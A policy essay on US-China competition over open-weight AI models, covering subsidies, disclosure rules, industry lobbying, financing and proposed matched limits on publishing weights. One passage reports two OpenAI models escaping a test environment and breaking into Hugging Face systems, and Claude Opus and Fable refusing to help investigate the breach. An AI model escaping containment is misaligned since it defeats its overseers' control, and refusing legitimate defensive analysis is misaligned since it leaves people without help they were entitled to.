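Customers who fear losing access to a hosted American model may want one that nobody can switch off, and the best available open-weight models are Chinese. If there were a good American open-weight model, restrictions would be less likely to push these customers to Chinese suppliers.

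American developers already publish several open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* also lists Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. But a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China finds that no American open-weight model offers the price and performance that customers want. Ergo's three-month lag behind Kimi K3.1 Pro supports the finding on performance. Price looks like less of an obstacle, since OpenAI can sell Luna, a closed model, for less than DeepSeek charges for V4 Pro.

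The main bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), is modest. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on August 27, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and a House subcommittee approved it on September 1. It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with the companies that make them, and publish comparisons with models from "foreign adversaries." The summary in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) mentions no money for developers. The bill is also far from passage. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor, and Evans's had cleared only a subcommittee.

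Others want to go further. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two committees behind the joint report, asked Trump on November 20 to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor, which would shield developers from liability if they meet set conditions.

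Federal computing for a training run of 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold, might cost roughly $174 million. This assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, so the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Experiments and staff could multiply the cost several times, and the government would have to pay again for each new generation. Still, the $4.98 billion that American phone companies needed to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment would cover the computing for about 28 such runs.

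China's experience with solar power suggests that subsidizing developers works better than subsidizing users. A Chinese city that subsidized solar installation could end up paying for panels made in another city. Similarly, a general subsidy for using open-weight models would probably go largely to Chinese ones, though government purchases limited to American models would avoid that problem. The solar experience is less encouraging about governments' ability to pick winners. Chinese cities built far more factories than the world needed, and a company that receives federal computing may still produce a model nobody wants.

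Subsidies also have to be consistent with any limits on publishing weights. Paying for an American model about as strong as the best Chinese one adds little risk, but paying for a much stronger one could give attackers new capabilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, but acknowledges that users can often remove safeguards easily. Safety work would therefore do more to protect honest users than to stop criminals, since a company has no reason to strip out its own agent's resistance to hijacking.

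### Discouraging Chinese models at home

Several American proposals aim to keep customers from starting to use Chinese models, or from staying with them.

| Measure | Status | Effect on a company running its own downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on government use | Law; the Pentagon had 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models | None, unless it does certain government work |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | It would have to name the models on its website |
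| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly under discussion in September 2026 | None directly, but American hosts might stop selling them |
| Entity List designation | Z.ai is on the list; Moonshot reportedly under consideration | None directly |
| Sanctions for improper distillation | A bill and a threat from the Treasury secretary | Unclear |

Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

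The newest proposal is to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury Department and a White House office have discussed it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The aim is to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb says it runs mostly American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

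Disclosure takes little effort, but some companies could not comply accurately. The joint report points out that developers can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Thomson Reuters, the owner of Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it says it has "substantially retrained," and officials would have to decide whether the retrained model still counts as Chinese. The government has the same problem. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

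Putting a developer on the Entity List can cut it off from American chips and services, as it did Huawei, but doesn't stop it from giving away its models. Z.ai is on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.3 model. Like the chip controls, a listing therefore affects how closely a rival can follow, but has little effect on who uses its models.

A draft bill from Representative Bill Huizenga is also meant to make it harder for the rival to follow. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). In a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI supports this kind of enforcement against fraudulent accounts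 and trade secret theft but opposes banning the models themselves.

The case for acting early comes from telecom. The joint report says officials warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was affordable and it worked. The report's second example is the Chinese drone maker DJI. It also cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap technology exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." That is good evidence that some people in China hope to make customers dependent, but the record of OpenRouter's customers suggests that most could leave a model within weeks.

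Banning or stigmatizing Chinese models would also have limited reach. American solar duties raised prices at home and won no customers abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that steep American tariffs on electric cars likewise led to higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese makers grew faster elsewhere. A ban would cost Chinese AI developers even less than a tariff costs a carmaker, because they earn nothing when an American company runs a downloaded copy of their model.

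### The July 2026 industry letter

Talk of restrictions prompted an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on July 24, 2026. It had 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and OpenAI, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency (*Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Sharma reports that by early September more than 230 other companies and organizations had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta.

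The letter argues that American leadership depends more on a broad, open industry than on any one leading model. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the letter warns against "premature restrictions on open models." The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because a developer loses control of a released model and modified copies are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also warns policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful copying.

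An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work of investigating the breach because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. Brookings reports that Hugging Face instead used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, and that the model helped the company work out what had happened.

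Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft rents out servers. Startups, meanwhile, want low prices. A separate letter from the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Later, in early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

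The letter makes a stronger case against restricting the weights of ordinary American models than against restricting weights in general. Its argument about defenders does not justify publishing the weights of a model that can build new attacks by itself, since the developer can give trusted defenders access without making the weights public.

### Financing foreign buyers

Cheap loans helped Huawei and ZTE a great deal, so an obvious remedy is for Washington to lend as well. Loans would influence what matters most abroad, which is whether customers leave American suppliers and whether those who leave stay away. A government with an American-built data center and engineers trained on American systems has less reason to turn to China after one interruption in access.

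American programs have delivered little so far. Sharma calls them "closer to paper than practice" and says American AI companies treat open models as a side project. An amendment proposed to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would require the State Department to write a strategy for getting American AI companies into foreign markets. It would have diplomats promote the "full AI stack," meaning chips, cloud services and models together (House Rules Committee, 2026). When the amendment was proposed, Huawei already had a cloud region in Egypt.

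Nvidia is the exception. It has made what it calls "sovereign AI" deals with governments that want national systems. But its interest is in selling chips, which run Qwen as well as they run Nemotron, so these deals protect American hardware sales more than the position of American models.

Subsidized credit costs the lender much less than the amount lent. On the terms in the earlier telecom example, the subsidy is about 22% of the loan, so financing a $500 million data center would cost the lender about $110 million, plus the risk of default. Chips also go out of date much sooner than base stations, so a borrower could still be paying for chips it had stopped using.

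The US government is in one way better placed on AI than Western governments were on telecom, when ZTE could offer Ethiopia both money and equipment. China can still offer money, but its chipmakers can't meet demand at home, and American companies have most of the world's AI computing capacity.

Credit would not make up for unreliable access, though. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a finance ministry might reasonably ask what happens to its loan if Washington cuts off the model. A written guarantee of access, or an open-weight model included in the package, would address that concern better than a lower interest rate.

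### What China already requires

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, dispute the assumption behind all the measures so far, that the United States restricts and China does not. China adopted rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023. A company that offers an AI service to the public there has to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, and their products must show the filing numbers. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. The American review, by comparison, is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days.

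Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that American caution was never unilateral. They are right that hundreds of filings show a fast-growing industry can operate with checks before release. But China's filing rules seem to have done little to limit hacking ability, the danger that worried Washington in June. The rules apply to services for the Chinese public, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes them as especially well developed for political censorship and monitoring. According to the joint report, NIST called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, and anyone outside China could download it.

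Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop developers from publishing weights whenever it wanted, and he infers from the continued releases that officials have found the risk acceptable. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet settled how to balance these goals.

Webster doesn't expect fear of dissidents to tip that balance either. The strongest models need expensive hardware, their developers train political limits into the weights, and the authorities closely monitor the platforms that reach large numbers of Chinese people. He thinks an AI-driven cyberattack on Chinese interests is a likelier trigger. Over several days in the fall of 2026, an attacker broke into some of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according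 to the joint report. Someone could presumably use the same tool against a bank in Shanghai.

Chinese officials are also considering direct controls. In early summer, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, says the limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offense. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, says controls on training data and chip designs were also under consideration.

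These plans look more like protection for a national asset than a safety measure, although worries about American models such as Mythos evidently played a part. An official court journal published a summary in which Chinese legal experts suggested three tiers. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would either stay unpublished or be released only within China. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights three weeks after the report of the meetings, and K3.1 Pro's in November, so no such limit seems to be in force yet.

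### If Beijing closed the supply

Existing copies would stay in use, but customers who wanted newer models would have to rent Chinese ones from the developers or use weaker American open-weight ones.

Prices would probably rise, since no outside host could undercut a developer that kept its weights private. Some customers would buy hosted access from Alibaba or Moonshot, but both would need chips to serve them. Others would return to American companies. Chinese developers would lose much of the attention that now attracts investors and engineers, which is one reason Beijing might prefer to leave the top tier open or to set its threshold high.

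The change would make a release restriction do more for American security. In the payoff model, marginal harm is 6 units a month. Withholding an American model therefore prevents 18 units if a Chinese developer publishes an equal one after three months, and 36 if no equal model is public for six months. The gain would disappear if American developers published an equally strong model in the meantime, and Chinese government hackers could keep using the withheld models in any case.

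The three-tier proposal would have a smaller effect because it would keep only the strongest models from the public. Developers could still publish last year's model, and most businesses would hardly notice.

### The case for matched limits

A matched limit would commit both countries to hold back models above an agreed level of danger. Suppose an American company develops such a model, a Chinese company equals it six months later, and China then withholds its own model for another year. The table shows how much harm this prevents, again assuming 6 units of harm a month.

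| | China publishes after six months | China withholds for a further year |
|---|---|---|
| The United States withholds | 36 | 108 |
| The United States publishes at once | 0 | 0 |

The matched limit prevents three times as much harm as an American restriction alone. American companies also lose fewer customers, since nobody can switch to an equally good Chinese model. If China breaks its promise, the United States ends up where it would have been acting alone, with 36 units and some lost business. Beijing would want a commitment from Washington too, because Chinese restraint achieves nothing once an American developer has published (bottom row).

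The concessions would be less evenly shared. A limit on publishing weights would barely affect Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep theirs private, but it would deprive Chinese developers of their main way to win foreign users. Beijing would surely ask for something in return, perhaps looser chip controls or limits on how American agencies use models like Mythos. Washington would find either hard to concede because it treats both as matters of national security.

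American companies would also need to follow the same limit. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI was selling a model nearly as strong. In September 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development, and on September 29 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with Trump. Both steps were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

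The United States and China have occasions to talk. They were preparing a dialogue on AI in July, and Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. An agreement between the two countries would cover nearly all of today's strongest models, but it would become less effective if a third country caught up, as the missile agreement did when China, which hadn't joined it, began selling armed drones.

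### How each side could check

A limit on publishing weights is easier to police than a limit on training because publication is visible. If a Chinese developer puts a forbidden model online, American testers can download it the same day, but the harm will already be done.

If the United States and China agreed to test models before release, they would have to trust each other with sensitive information. The American scheme relies on classified tests run by the National Security Agency, which will not want to show Chinese officials which attacks it considers dangerous. Chinese developers would be giving unreleased models to an American agency that could study them for weaknesses. Each side could test its own models and publish only the results, but the other could not confirm them until the weights were released.

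Even honest testers could pass a model that later gains a dangerous skill when someone trains it further. A government could also let a developer leak its weights and call the leak a theft.

Some of the groundwork for an international agreement exists. Congress gave NIST $10 million for fiscal 2026 to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate how far behind they are. A draft House spending bill from the spring went further, calling for work on "verification approaches for potential international agreements," according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The tests that NIST's center runs on published Chinese models could be used to set the threshold for an agreement, because they measure the capabilities of models anyone can already download.

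The same tests would be useful without an agreement. Washington could write each restriction to expire when testers find that a public open-weight model is as capable as the restricted one. The government would give up almost no security, and American companies could compete for customers again.
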